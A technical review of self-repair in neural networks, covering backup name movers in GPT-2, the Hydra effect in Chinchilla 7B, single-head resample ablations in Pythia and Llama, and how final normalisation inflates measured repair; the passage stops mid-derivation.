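### Is a dormant pathway an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called their result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group developed DAS, the search method being criticized, reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that such pathways are facts about how a network represents information, and that a good method should find them.

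Wu and colleagues mainly argue that the test for an illusion also rejects directions that are plainly genuine. In the copying network, the third unit carries the signal. They split its direction, (0, 0, 1), into a part that cannot affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that can, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Replacing a value of 1 with 5 along the full direction gives an output of 5. Using only the part that can affect the output gives 1.8. The output changes by only a fifth as much, so the third unit looks illusory too.

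This result depends on the length of the vector. Makelov and colleagues define the intervention for vectors of length 1, but the shortened vector has a length of about 0.45. Although Wu and colleagues state that rescaling it would make the apparent illusion larger, rescaling removes the illusion in this network. The hidden units become (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. But the supposedly illusory diagonal then also passes the test. The network has a single output, so only one direction in its hidden space can affect it, and both candidates reduce to that direction. The example therefore does not show whether the test works in a larger model.

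The evidence from GPT-2 small is also disputed. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and got similar numbers, but they stress that replacing the direction in the MLP layer changed the model's answer in only about 4% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything relevant. They also show how measuring the lead in logits can exaggerate an effect. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, its lead halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original study that several components usually share a signal, so a change of about half the lead is large for one component, even if it rarely changes the answer alone. The logit measure is more relevant to self-repair, since compensation consists of partial changes in a logit whether or not the answer changes.

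Makelov and colleagues reported a similar effect on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger model. Replacing a hidden activation along one direction could make the model complete a sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Rome", but the effect disappeared when they replaced the whole activation. Wu and colleagues object that this experiment fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Many directions might pass such a test without representing anything general.

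Both groups accept that an intervention can activate a route in a network that its ordinary computation does not use. They disagree about whether finding such a route reveals something about the network. The same disagreement could arise over a later component that restores the right answer only after an ablation. Wu and colleagues' main text does not measure self-repair either, so the exchange offers no evidence on how common such components are.

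### Harmless and harmful divergence

Grant and colleagues take up the wider question of when an unnatural activation matters. They call an activation divergent if it lies outside the range that the model naturally produces for the relevant class of inputs. A divergence is harmless to many claims if later computation ignores it. For example, if the next layer multiplies an activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, adding a vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$ changes nothing:

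$$W(h + v) = Wh$$

Similarly, if a later layer uses only the sign of a value, changing that value from 3 to 1 doesn't change the output, even if it creates a combination of values that never occurs on ordinary inputs.

A divergence is harmful, or "pernicious" in their terms, if it activates a hidden pathway or changes the model's behaviour in some other context. They construct a network with four inputs and three hidden units that assigns an activation to class A if the hidden units' total is positive. One of the hidden units computes

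$$\max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The natural activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). This unit outputs 0 for all four. To turn B into A, a researcher might add the difference between the two class averages, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B activation becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The normally inactive unit now outputs 0.5 while the others output 0, and the network switches to A. No natural A activates that unit, even though the intervention appears to confirm that the difference vector captures how the network recognises A. The second B activation also switches to A, but through a unit that natural inputs do use.

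The same network is an exception to the rule that mean ablation keeps whatever all the reference texts share. The average of the two natural A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and all three hidden units output 0 for it. The network therefore does not assign the average to class A, although both activations belong to A.

A hidden pathway can also leave the output unchanged in one context but alter it in another. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a context signal that favours it. When the signal is weak, the network still outputs A under the altered activation. When the signal is 0.9, it outputs C, although that signal would not be enough to produce C in an ordinary run. A researcher who tested only weak signals would miss this side effect.

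Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being tested. Grant and colleagues note that a change with no effect on the output can still undermine a claim about the layers in between. Claims about self-repair concern those layers. If later components fully compensate for an ablation, the output does not change, so a small change in the output does not show that the replacement was harmless or that the later components behaved normally.

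Grant and colleagues also measured divergence in trained models under three interventions. These were adding the difference between two averages, replacing activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks an activation down into a small number of features), and a variant of DAS. All three produced activations that were further from the natural ones than natural activations were from each other. Grant and colleagues caution that this doesn't make the methods invalid. None of the three is standard zero, mean or resample ablation of a whole component, and they report no measurement of self-repair in the main text.

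One of their suggested safeguards, checking whether an intervention switches on units that natural inputs leave off, would be useful in self-repair experiments. After an ablation, a researcher could list the neurons that restore the logit and look for ordinary texts that activate them. If many texts do, the compensation at least uses parts that the model normally uses. If none do, the result is ambiguous, because it could come from a fully dormant backup or from an accidental response to a strange input.

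## Do language models compensate when whole attention layers are resample-ablated?

Later layers do compensate, at least in the one large model where researchers have measured this in detail. McGrath and colleagues replaced the outputs of whole attention layers with those layers' outputs on other prompts. At middle depths, later layers restored about 70% of the loss in the logit, partly because a later attention layer contributed more and partly because MLP layers reduced the logit less. The first report of such behaviour, in GPT-2 small, was open to doubt because it replaced outputs with an average and because the model was trained with dropout. McGrath and colleagues' experiment addresses both doubts.

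### Backup name movers in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues built their two-name sentences, such as the one about Mary and John, by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and others use this to steer the name movers' attention away from "John". The name movers then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The three main name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. To check that these heads copy names, they calculated what each would output if it attended to a single name. In over 95% of cases, that name was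 among the five tokens the head promoted most, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to names in the same way but lower the names' logits. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that they make the model's prediction less confident, which reduces the loss when it is wrong.

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They ablated all three main name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages over altered prompts because zero ablation had given noisy results. The correct name's logit lead over the other name fell by only 5%, or about 0.18, even though those three heads had seemed to produce it.

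Wang and colleagues kept the name movers ablated and measured the direct effects of the other heads again. Several heads that had contributed little to the right name's lead now contributed the most. The researchers gave the name "backup name mover heads" to eight heads that had no other known role and changed the lead by more than 2%, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like the regular name movers. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both, and the remaining two attend mainly to "John", the wrong answer.

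Of the two negative name movers, one also lowered the right name's lead less than before, and the other, head 10.7, began to raise it. Part of this change doesn't require backup, because a head that suppresses whatever earlier heads promote has less to suppress once those heads are ablated. Rushing and Nanda credit McDougall and colleagues with finding this pattern in copy suppression heads. But a head that only stops suppressing should have an effect near zero, so the change of sign in 10.7 suggests that something else also happened.

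The averaged replacement makes it harder to tell what the backup heads respond to. Each average blends outputs from several sentences with different names, so it probably promotes no single name strongly, and the backup heads might have reacted to a missing name. A real output from a sentence about Alice would instead promote a specific wrong name. Wang and colleagues' ablation of the name movers does not show whether the same backup heads would take over in that case.

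Some evidence suggests that the backups are not purely a product of ablation. Rushing and Nanda found that, with nothing ablated, backup name movers copy names on some ordinary text, though not on this task. Rushing and Nanda also fed the backups the residual stream that the name movers read, and the backups began to copy names. They interpret this as a sign that both groups respond to the same cue. This second test is weaker evidence because, as they note, it amounts to zero-ablating every layer in between.

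### The dropout hypothesis

Wang and colleagues hypothesized that the backups came from dropout, but stated that both the cause and the mechanism of the compensation were unclear. Dropout sets random values to zero during training, so a model does better if it can manage without any particular value, and spare copies of useful heads are one way to achieve this.

The dropout hypothesis would explain why a model is protected against a kind of damage that never occurs in use. However, ordinary dropout removes scattered values, whereas the experiment removed three entire heads, so a model could be robust to the first without being robust to the second. Researchers can test the hypothesis by checking whether a model trained without dropout compensates much less, or not at all.

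### Replacing every layer of Chinchilla 7B

McGrath and colleagues originally planned to automate ablation studies, but began to study compensation when they saw how the network changed under repeated ablations. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, with 32 layers. It was trained without any form of dropout, including the variants that switch off whole layers.

Their prompts came from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements that other researchers had built to test methods for editing a model's knowledge. Each prompt gives a subject and a relation and stops before the answer, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". They used 1,209 prompts and, for each one, tracked the logit of the intact model's most likely next token.

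The experiment compares every layer's direct effect before and after an ablation:

1. Run the prompt normally and record the direct effect of each attention layer and each MLP layer at the last position.
2. Run it again, but replace the output of one layer with the output that the same layer gives on another prompt.
3. Let all later layers respond, and record their direct effects again.
4. Repeat with replacements from 15 other prompts and average the results.

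McGrath and colleagues then added up the changes in the later layers to get what they call the compensatory effect. For an ablated attention layer $m$, it is

$$\text{CE} = \sum_{l>m} \Delta\text{DE}(\text{attention}_l) + \sum_{l\ge m} \Delta\text{DE}(\text{MLP}_l)$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is a layer's direct effect in the ablated run minus its direct effect in the intact run. The second sum starts at $m$ because the MLP layer at each depth comes after the attention layer. The following numbers are invented to show how the calculation works.

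| Part of the model | Direct effect, intact | Direct effect, ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablated attention layer | 2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| A later attention layer | 0.5 | 1.3 | +0.8 |
| Later MLP layers together | −1.5 | −0.9 | +0.6 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.6 |

Here the compensatory effect is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, which is 70% of the 2.0 that the ablated layer used to contribute. The later attention layer contributes more than before, and the MLP layers still lower the logit, but by less.

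### Growth in attention, less erasure in MLP layers

Both kinds of change appeared in Chinchilla 7B. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more to the top token than it had in the intact model, while the other later attention layers hardly changed. The researchers named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical creature that grows new heads to replace severed ones.

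The response may be concentrated because most later layers did not use anything that layer 18 had written. Alternatively, layer 20 may have both replaced the lost contribution to the logit and supplied the information that other layers needed. McGrath and colleagues point out that telling these explanations apart would require ablating several layers at once.

The late MLP layers responded differently. In the intact model, many of them lower the logit of the token that the attention layers promote, an effect McGrath and colleagues call erasure. After the ablation, this effect was smaller but followed the same pattern across layers. They suggest that the MLP layers may manage what the residual stream holds. They leave open whether erasure also recalibrates the model's confidence, which would resemble the hedging that Wang and colleagues proposed for negative name movers.

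This distinction matters for the question of artefacts because erasure happens in every run and needs no special response to an ablation, while the growth of layer 20 is harder to explain this way. However, a layer's direct effect is the sum of its heads' effects, some of which may be negative. In GPT-2 small, layer 10 contains a regular name mover, several backups and a negative name mover. If Chinchilla's layer 20 is similarly mixed, its growth could come from new support for the answer, weaker suppression of it, or both. McGrath and colleagues did not examine individual heads, so their measurements cannot separate these possibilities.

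### How much the later layers restore

McGrath and colleagues described their first examples as largely anecdotal, then ablated every layer on all 1,209 prompts. Ablating an early attention layer had a large total effect even though the layer had almost no direct effect, because later layers depended on its output. Ablating one of the last few layers had little effect beyond the direct one, because few layers come after it to respond. In the layers between, the compensatory effect closely followed the direct effect of the ablated layer.

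Direct and compensatory effects were most closely related at layer 23, where a straight line accounted for 92% of the variance. The slope of the line, not the share of variance it accounts for, indicates how much of the loss the model restored. If three prompts had direct effects of 1, 2 and 3, and compensation of 0.7, 1.4 and 2.1, a line would account for 100% of the variance although the model restored only 70% of each loss. The slope was below one at every layer after layer 13, so these ablations still reduced the logit on the whole. McGrath and colleagues estimate that at middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the later layers restored about 70% of the reduction.

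The slope measures how much compensation increases with each additional unit of direct effect. It equals the share restored only if the line passes through zero. The 70% is therefore best taken as a summary of a trend across prompts, and it may not hold for a particular prompt.

The mix of mechanisms also shifted with depth. When McGrath and colleagues ablated earlier layers, changes in attention made up considerably more of the response. By layer 22 the MLP response predicted the compensation better, and at layer 23 almost all of the compensation came from reduced erasure. The 92% figure, which they attribute to the Hydra effect in one passage, therefore mostly reflects MLP layers cancelling less, and is much weaker evidence for backup attention layers. It is also the highest value among all the attention layers, so it is not typical.

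Even so, the close fit counts against the idea that the compensation is an accident. If an output from the wrong prompt merely caused errors in the later layers, there would be no obvious reason for those errors to push the right token up, especially on the prompts where the ablated layer had contributed most. Erasure predicts this pattern. It also fits the view of Ahmad and colleagues that much apparent repair comes from parts that counteract a signal in every run.

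### The scale used for the ablated runs

An ablation can change the scale by which the final normalisation divides the residual stream. The later layers' direct effects in the ablated run, and therefore what the 70% includes, depend on whether a researcher uses the scale from the intact run or the ablated one.

McGrath and colleagues state that they fixed the scale at its value in the forward pass, but do not restate which forward pass they mean for the ablated runs. They also write that a layer that does not come after the ablated one keeps exactly the same direct effect, which is true in general only if they used the scale from the intact run. Suppose such a layer contributes 2 when the scale is 10, and the ablation reduces the scale to 9.5. With the new scale, its contribution would be 2 × 10 / 9.5, or about 2.1, even though its output had not changed.

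On this reading, the compensatory effect includes changes in the later layers' outputs but excludes any boost from the final normalisation. Rushing and Nanda's self-repair formula includes that boost, so the two measures can differ for the same ablation, and percentages from the two studies are not directly comparable. Normalisation can still affect the result when the final scale is fixed, because most transformers also normalise the residual stream before each layer reads it. In an ablated run, those earlier steps can still change how strongly later layers respond.

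McGrath and colleagues calculated the total effect from the logits of the complete ablated run, in which the final normalisation scale could change. Normalisation may therefore partly explain why they found that the total effect is usually smaller than the direct effect, but it should not have contributed to the 70% figure.

### How far the result reaches

The experiment shows that compensation does not require zero ablation, since every replacement was an output that the same layer had produced on real text. Compensation does not require dropout either. McGrath and colleagues say that they disproved Wang and colleagues' dropout hypothesis, and it does fail as a general explanation of self-repair. But the two studies used different models, tasks and sizes of component, so dropout may still have increased the number of backups in GPT-2 small. Testing this would require two copies of the same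 model, one trained with dropout and one without.

The result is less conclusive about whether ordinary inputs ever trigger this compensation. The combination of activations in the ablated run was still unnatural, and replacing an entire attention layer is a large change. Rushing and Nanda suspected that whole-layer ablation might be too drastic, which could explain why a layer's direct effect often failed to predict the total effect of ablating it. They therefore moved on to ablating single heads.

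*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tests whether compensation in a vision model depends on the size of the disturbance. It compares removing a block of layers with control disturbances of the same size, at the same place, that are unrelated to what the block computed. Compensation depended on the block's content, not on the size of the disturbance. If the same holds for language models, the size of a whole-layer replacement alone would not explain the Hydra effect. McGrath and colleagues ran no such control, and results from an image model with a different architecture are only indirect evidence about language models.

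The prompts are also narrow, since all of them ask for a fact that the model knows, and the replacements come from the same collection. Wang and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to preserve two parts that do exactly the same thing, but that two parts with different roles can behave the same way on a small range of text. So backups that look interchangeable on factual statements, or on sentences with two names, might behave differently on other text. McGrath and colleagues list as open questions whether the effect occurs throughout the training data and whether the same heads take over in different contexts.

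Results also varied widely between individual replacements, so the evidence for compensation is strong when averaged over many replacements and prompts but much weaker for any single run.

### A different test in models for tables

Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, looked for the same effect in six tabular foundation models. These are transformers that predict a missing column in a table, using the rows that have labels to fill in the rest without any further training. The researchers tested the models on 49 binary classification tasks, skipping one layer at a time. A skipped layer adds nothing to the residual stream, so this is a form of zero ablation.

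They also trained a separate decoder for each layer to turn the model's state at that depth into a prediction. This let them track performance through the layers after a skipped one. They defined self-repair as a drop in performance followed by a recovery, and found that it generally occurred except when they skipped the first layer. It was especially clear in the middle and later layers of the TabPFN(v2) model.

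Performance can recover in this way without any later layer changing what it contributes. Suppose layers 5 to 8 each add some evidence for the right label in every run, and a researcher skips layer 4. The decoder after layer 5 was trained on intact runs, so it may predict poorly from a state that lacks layer 4's output. By layer 8, the usual additions may have made up most of the difference. Performance would have dropped and recovered, but McGrath and colleagues' compensatory effect would be zero because each later layer added the same output as in an intact run.

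Balef and colleagues recognise that robustness at the final layer could come from redundancy rather than repair, and they introduced their decoders to investigate this. The decoders show where performance recovers, but they cannot fully separate the two explanations without measurements of direct effects before and after the ablation. The performance measure also depends only on how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, so a loss of confidence that leaves the ranking intact does not change the score.

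Other results on these models suggest that redundancy is common. Balef and colleagues trained a small model that applies a single layer six times. It performed almost as well as a model with six separate layers, with 20% of the parameters. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports that an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) can replace almost any single block. In the models with one type of attention, no such replacement changed the performance score by more than 0.007. Two models with attention along both rows and columns each had one block that the map could not replace without serious harm. If a later layer already performs most of a block's computation, or that computation is simple enough for an affine map, the model can tolerate losing the block without any later layer compensating.

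## Do they compensate when single heads are resample-ablated on ordinary text?

Language models also compensate for the loss of a single head on ordinary text, but on average only partly, and the amount varies widely from token to token. The main evidence comes from Rushing and Nanda, who examined whether self-repair extends beyond narrow sets of prompts and the ablation of whole layers.

### One head at a time

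Their main model was Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They ran it on a million tokens of The Pile, the large text collection that its developers had trained it on. For each token and each head, they took three steps:

1. Record the head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token, which is the one that actually follows in the text.
2. Run the model again, with the head's output replaced by one that the same head gave on other text from the collection.
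3. Record the new logit of the same token.

McGrath and colleagues tracked the token to which the model gave the highest probability. Tracking the actual next token also covers the many cases where the model predicts badly.

Rushing and Nanda repeated the measurement on six other models: Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M, the small, medium and large versions of GPT-2, and Llama-7B. They used fewer tokens for GPT-2 large and Llama-7B.

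### How to read the plot

Their plot for Pythia-1B has one point for each head. The horizontal position is the head's direct effect, averaged over all the tokens, and the vertical position is the average change in the logit after the ablation. If nothing later responds, removing a head that adds 0.5 lowers the logit by 0.5, so the point lies on the diagonal line $y = -x$. If later parts restore everything, the logit doesn't change and the point lies on the horizontal axis. Partial repair puts the point between the two:

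$$-1 < \frac{\Delta\text{logit}}{\text{DE}_{\text{head}}} < 0$$

If the logit falls by only 0.2 instead, the ratio is −0.4 and the point is 0.3 above the diagonal. This distance equals the self-repair. A point below the diagonal on this side of the plot indicates downstream breakage. For heads that oppose the correct token, the diagonal is above the axis, but partial repair still puts their points between the diagonal and the axis.

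The plot uses the head's original direct effect instead of the change in it, so it overstates the repair of any head whose replacement still favours the correct token. Rushing and Nanda used the actual change when they compared the seven models, which avoided this problem.

Many of Pythia-1B's heads, including some in the last layer, lay between the diagonal and the axis, which indicates partial compensation. Attention and MLP layers at the same depth run in parallel in this model, so only the final normalisation could have compensated for ablating the last layer's heads.

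### Why they selected 2% of the tokens

Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens. Suppose a head adds 1 to the correct logit on 2% of tokens and nothing on the rest, and later components restore 0.4 when it is ablated. Averaged over all tokens, the direct effect is 0.02 and the repair is 0.008, which unrelated fluctuations could easily hide. For the comparison across models, Rushing and Nanda therefore ranked the tokens by each head's direct effect and kept the top 2%, or 20,000 out of a million, to measure repair of the head's actual role rather than noise.

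This selection probably makes the average repair larger than on a typical token. When one head strongly supports the correct token, other components are likely to support it too, and Rushing and Nanda note that this strengthens the effect of the final normalisation. Components that suppress confident predictions may also be more active on these tokens, so an ablation could reduce their suppression by more.

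The selection also leaves out tokens on which a head promotes a wrong answer, so the averages don't show whether later components would correct its mistakes. Because each head has its own set of tokens, a difference between two heads may partly come from differences in their text.

Within these limits, the pattern was similar in all seven models. Ablating early heads tended to cause breakage, presumably because many later components depend on them. When heads in later layers were ablated, downstream components compensated for many of them, though heads in the same layer differed considerably. The compensation was incomplete on average, so ablating these heads still caused a small but noticeable change in the logit.

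### Large differences between tokens

Rushing and Nanda reject the idea that heads recover a fixed percentage of their loss, because recovery varies both between heads and between tokens. McGrath and colleagues' estimate that middle layers recover about 70% of their loss might otherwise suggest such a rule.

One plot shows four heads in Pythia-410M on 5,000 individual tokens. For L22H11 (head 11 in layer 22) and L20H6, there was repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, later parts of the model restored far less than the head had contributed to the correct token's logit, and on others they restored far more, so that logit was higher with the head ablated.

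For the other two heads, L23H1 and L20H14, the direct effect had no clear relation to the change in the logit. This is more surprising for L20H14, which has a substantial direct effect. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the model may repair the loss of this head almost completely. That would keep the logit nearly constant however much the head had contributed. But the relation could also disappear if the head strongly influenced later heads, because those indirect effects might outweigh its direct effect. The logit would then still change a lot, but in ways the direct effect did not predict.

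Self-repair percentages are unreliable for individual tokens. If a head has a direct effect of 0.01 and the logit rises by 0.19 when the head is ablated, the formula gives a repair of 0.2, or 2,000% of the direct effect. A few such tokens can dominate an average, so Rushing and Nanda report repair mainly in logits.

Some of the scatter may come from the replacements, as it did when McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers. If each token in the plot had only one replacement, its position would depend partly on the text that replacement came from.

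Ahmad and colleagues dispute the conclusion that self-repair is too irregular to have a single explanation. In their true-or-false test, a single formula links a later unit's contribution to the strength of the signal it responds to:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 when the signal is intact, 0 when it favours neither answer, and −1 when it fully favours the opposite answer. The constant "own" is what the unit contributes at $\lambda = 0$, and $\gamma$ is negative if the unit counteracts the signal. With $\gamma = -0.3$, the unit's contribution rises by 0.3 when a replacement neutralises the signal and by 0.6 when it reverses the signal. The amount of compensation therefore depends on the replacement, even though the unit follows the same rule. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines at three signal strengths, and these lines predicted the results at two strengths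 in between with a median error of 9% of each unit's range.

This could explain why the amount of repair varies, but it explains less convincingly why the proportion varies. If the ablated head's direct effect scales with its signal, a fixed $\gamma$ compensates for a fixed share of the loss. Something else must also differ between tokens, such as which later units are active, for later parts of the model to overcorrect on one token and hardly respond on another.

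### Neurons that cancel less

To find out what produces the repair, Rushing and Nanda looked at individual neurons in the last MLP layer. They focused on anti-erasure, the weakening of erasure after an ablation. For example, if an earlier component adds 1 to a logit and a later one adds −0.7 in response, removing the first also removes the −0.7. The logit then falls by 0.3 instead of 1, a repair of 0.7.

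The cancelling must depend on the earlier component. If a third component further upstream caused both the 1 and the −0.7, ablating the earlier component would leave the −0.7 in place, and the logit would fall by the full 1.

*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) shows this kind of dependence between attention heads in a four-layer model. Six heads in one layer together erased 90.7% of what an earlier head had written to the residual stream. When the researchers stopped the six heads from reading the earlier head's output, about 85% of the erasure in their layer disappeared.

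Rushing and Nanda found a similar pattern in neurons. They resample-ablated L10H11 in Pythia-160M, a head just before the last MLP layer, and selected the 2% of tokens on which that layer repaired the most. The neuron that contributed most to the repair on each token usually had a negative direct effect in the intact model and a less negative one after the ablation. The layer as a whole nearly always supported the correct token, so measuring only the whole layer would have missed the neurons with negative effects.

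Selecting the neuron with the largest increase also favours neurons that started low, so random changes could produce part of this pattern. But random changes, unlike reduced erasure, give no particular reason to expect the neurons to stay negative after the ablation.

They then tested one head in each of four models and measured how much of its direct effect each neuron in the last MLP layer restored. In Llama-7B, where that layer has 11,008 neurons, the top neuron for each token restored 10% of the direct effect of head L30H8 in over 40% of cases. A few neurons can therefore account for a large part of the repair on a given token.

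Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of the neurons in the layer hardly respond, while the other 40% change by small amounts that partly cancel out. The few largest repairs can therefore add up to more than the layer's total repair. Reduced erasure doesn't explain all of the repair, because in Llama-7B only the top repairing neuron had a negative direct effect on average before the ablation. The others near the top of the list were mostly not erasing the correct token.

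The neurons responsible also differ between texts. For L10H11 in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that repaired most on each of the selected tokens. No neuron was on the list for more than 16% of the tokens, so no small fixed group repairs this head everywhere. The lists are still far from random, since ten neurons drawn at random from the layer's 3,072 would include any given neuron only about 0.3% of the time. Rushing and Nanda suspect that different neurons erase different kinds of predictions.

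McGrath and colleagues had raised the related possibility that whole MLP layers erase in response to the model's internal computations rather than to any recognisable feature of the text. If so, looking for a common topic or word in the texts that activate an erasure neuron may not reveal what the neuron does.

### Can circuit searches still find the important parts?

To find a circuit, the small set of components that produces a behaviour, researchers often ablate components and keep those whose removal does the most damage. Rushing and Nanda think incomplete repair need not ruin this search, because researchers only need to know whether a component belongs to the circuit, not its exact effect.

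The following invented example shows when the argument works. A researcher keeps every head whose ablation lowers the logit by at least 0.1.

| Head | Direct effect | Share repaired | Fall in the logit | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 70% | 0.60 | Yes |
| B | 0.4 | 70% | 0.12 | Yes |
| C | 0.4 | 90% | 0.04 | No |
| D | 0.05 | 0% | 0.05 | No |

Head A would stay above the cutoff even if its repair rate were much higher. Heads B and C make equal direct contributions, but the search keeps only B and ranks C below D, whose direct contribution is an eighth of C's. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that uneven repair can cause such errors for borderline components, and that repair may be complete or excessive on narrow sets of prompts.

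This exception matters because circuit searches often use narrow prompts. Gong and colleagues tested how well ablating one head at a time identifies the eight backup name movers in the task with two names. They measured how often a method ranks a random backup above a random other head, so guessing would score 0.5. Ablating single heads scored 0.603, while comparing each head's effect before and after removing the main name movers scored 0.941.

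Gong and colleagues also removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage and changed the output by a similar amount. Removing these sets identified the backups with a score of only about 0.40, which suggests that the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. When the name movers were removed and the backups were held at their outputs from the intact model, the right name's lead fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response restores part of that lead.

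A search can also underestimate redundant heads even if no later component responds to the ablation. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examines induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed it the first time. Mean-ablating the five strongest induction heads in each model removed between 3.6% (in GPT-2 large) and 63.7% of the improvement the model gets from repetition.

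Rushing and Nanda had the informal impression that models do not repair induction heads. The two observations are compatible if other heads already do similar work in the intact model, because those heads would not need to change their contributions after the ablation. A researcher who ablated only the five heads would still underestimate their importance.

Some circuits have no easily found substitute. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers removed the circuits they had found for animacy, which distinguishes living things from objects. They then searched the rest of each of the four models again and recovered almost nothing. They acknowledge that the search could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

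### Have later studies repeated the experiment?

No published study appears to have repeated the full experiment, with single heads, resample ablation and general text, on models released in 2025 or 2026, but later work covers parts of it. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) applies Rushing and Nanda's measure to head 9.9, one of the main name movers, during further training on the task with two names. Self-repair grew steadily until its behaviour changed abruptly. The researchers suspect that the number of backup heads had increased, but did not establish the cause.

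*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) reports self-repair in newer models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, but it uses the term for compensation between attention scores, the numbers that determine how much a head attends to each token. This differs from compensation after a whole head is ablated.

In the closest later work, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They zero-ablated groups of heads that retrieve the right name in the task with two names. To compare the models fairly, they estimated how much each would restore after a direct loss of 0.5 in the right name's lead over the wrong one. The smallest model restored about 0.55, slightly more than it had lost, while the largest restored only about 0.12.

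Much of the difference came from copy suppression heads, which lower the logit of a name that earlier heads promote. Without ablation, they reduced the right name's lead by about 1.1 in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so the largest model had much less suppression to remove. Other heads also compensated less in the largest model. In a separate test with a direct loss of about 0.8, they made up about 80% of the loss that remained after suppression weakened in the smallest model, compared with about 9% in the largest.

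Gupta and colleagues confirmed the trend in another family of models, OPT. Rushing and Nanda had found self-repair at every size they tested, up to 7 billion parameters. The newer results are a reason not to assume that much larger models compensate to the same degree. But they come from zero ablation on a single task, so repair of single heads on general text may not shrink with size in the same way.

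## Does the measured compensation change with the ablation method?

The measured compensation changes with the ablation method, at least the part that comes from the final normalisation. Zero ablation usually shrinks the residual stream more than mean or resample ablation does. The model then divides the stream by a smaller number, which amplifies whatever remains in it. Rushing and Nanda compared the three methods on a few attention heads and found that the choice of method can turn an expected fall in the correct token's logit into a rise. It is much less clear whether the responses of later heads and MLP layers also differ, because nobody appears to have measured them under all three methods.

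### Repair with no later component

Rushing and Nanda isolate the effect of normalisation by considering a head in the last layer of a model whose attention and MLP layers run in parallel. Only the final normalisation comes after this head, so one might expect ablating the head to change the logit by exactly the change in its direct effect.

Let $r$ be the final residual stream, $S$ the normalisation scale and $L$ the correct token's direction in the unembedding matrix. Leaving aside a constant, the logit in the intact run is

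$$\text{logit} = \frac{r\cdot L}{S}$$

The ablation changes the head's output by $\Delta H$, so the stream becomes $r + \Delta H$ and the scale becomes $S'$. The new logit is

$$\text{logit}' = \frac{(r+\Delta H)\cdot L}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\frac{r\cdot L}{S} + \frac{\Delta H\cdot L}{S}\right) = \frac{S}{S'}\,(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE})$$

The last step works because Rushing and Nanda measure direct effects with the original scale. Subtracting the original logit gives their formula:

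$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

The first term is the change from rescaling the original logit. The second is the lost direct effect, which the new scale also enlarges slightly. Subtracting $\Delta\text{DE}$ from both sides gives the self-repair:

$$\text{self-repair} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE})$$

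Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10 and the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5.

| $S/S'$ | Change from rescaling the original logit | Rescaled loss | Change in the logit | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 1.02 | +0.20 | −0.51 | −0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1.05 | +0.50 | −0.525 | −0.025 | 0.475 |
| 1.06 | +0.60 | −0.53 | +0.07 | 0.57 |

If the scale falls by about 5%, the repair looks complete. If it falls a little further, the model appears to overcorrect, although no later component has acted.

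The amount of repair depends mostly on the token's whole logit, not on the head's contribution to it, so normalisation can produce the extreme percentages described earlier. With a ratio of 1.02, ablating a head that added only 0.01 would produce a repair of about 0.2.

The effect also depends on how researchers measure the output. A smaller scale enlarges the wrong tokens' logits as well as the right one's. The gap between two tokens $a$ and $b$ grows by

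$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)(\text{logit}_a - \text{logit}_b)$$

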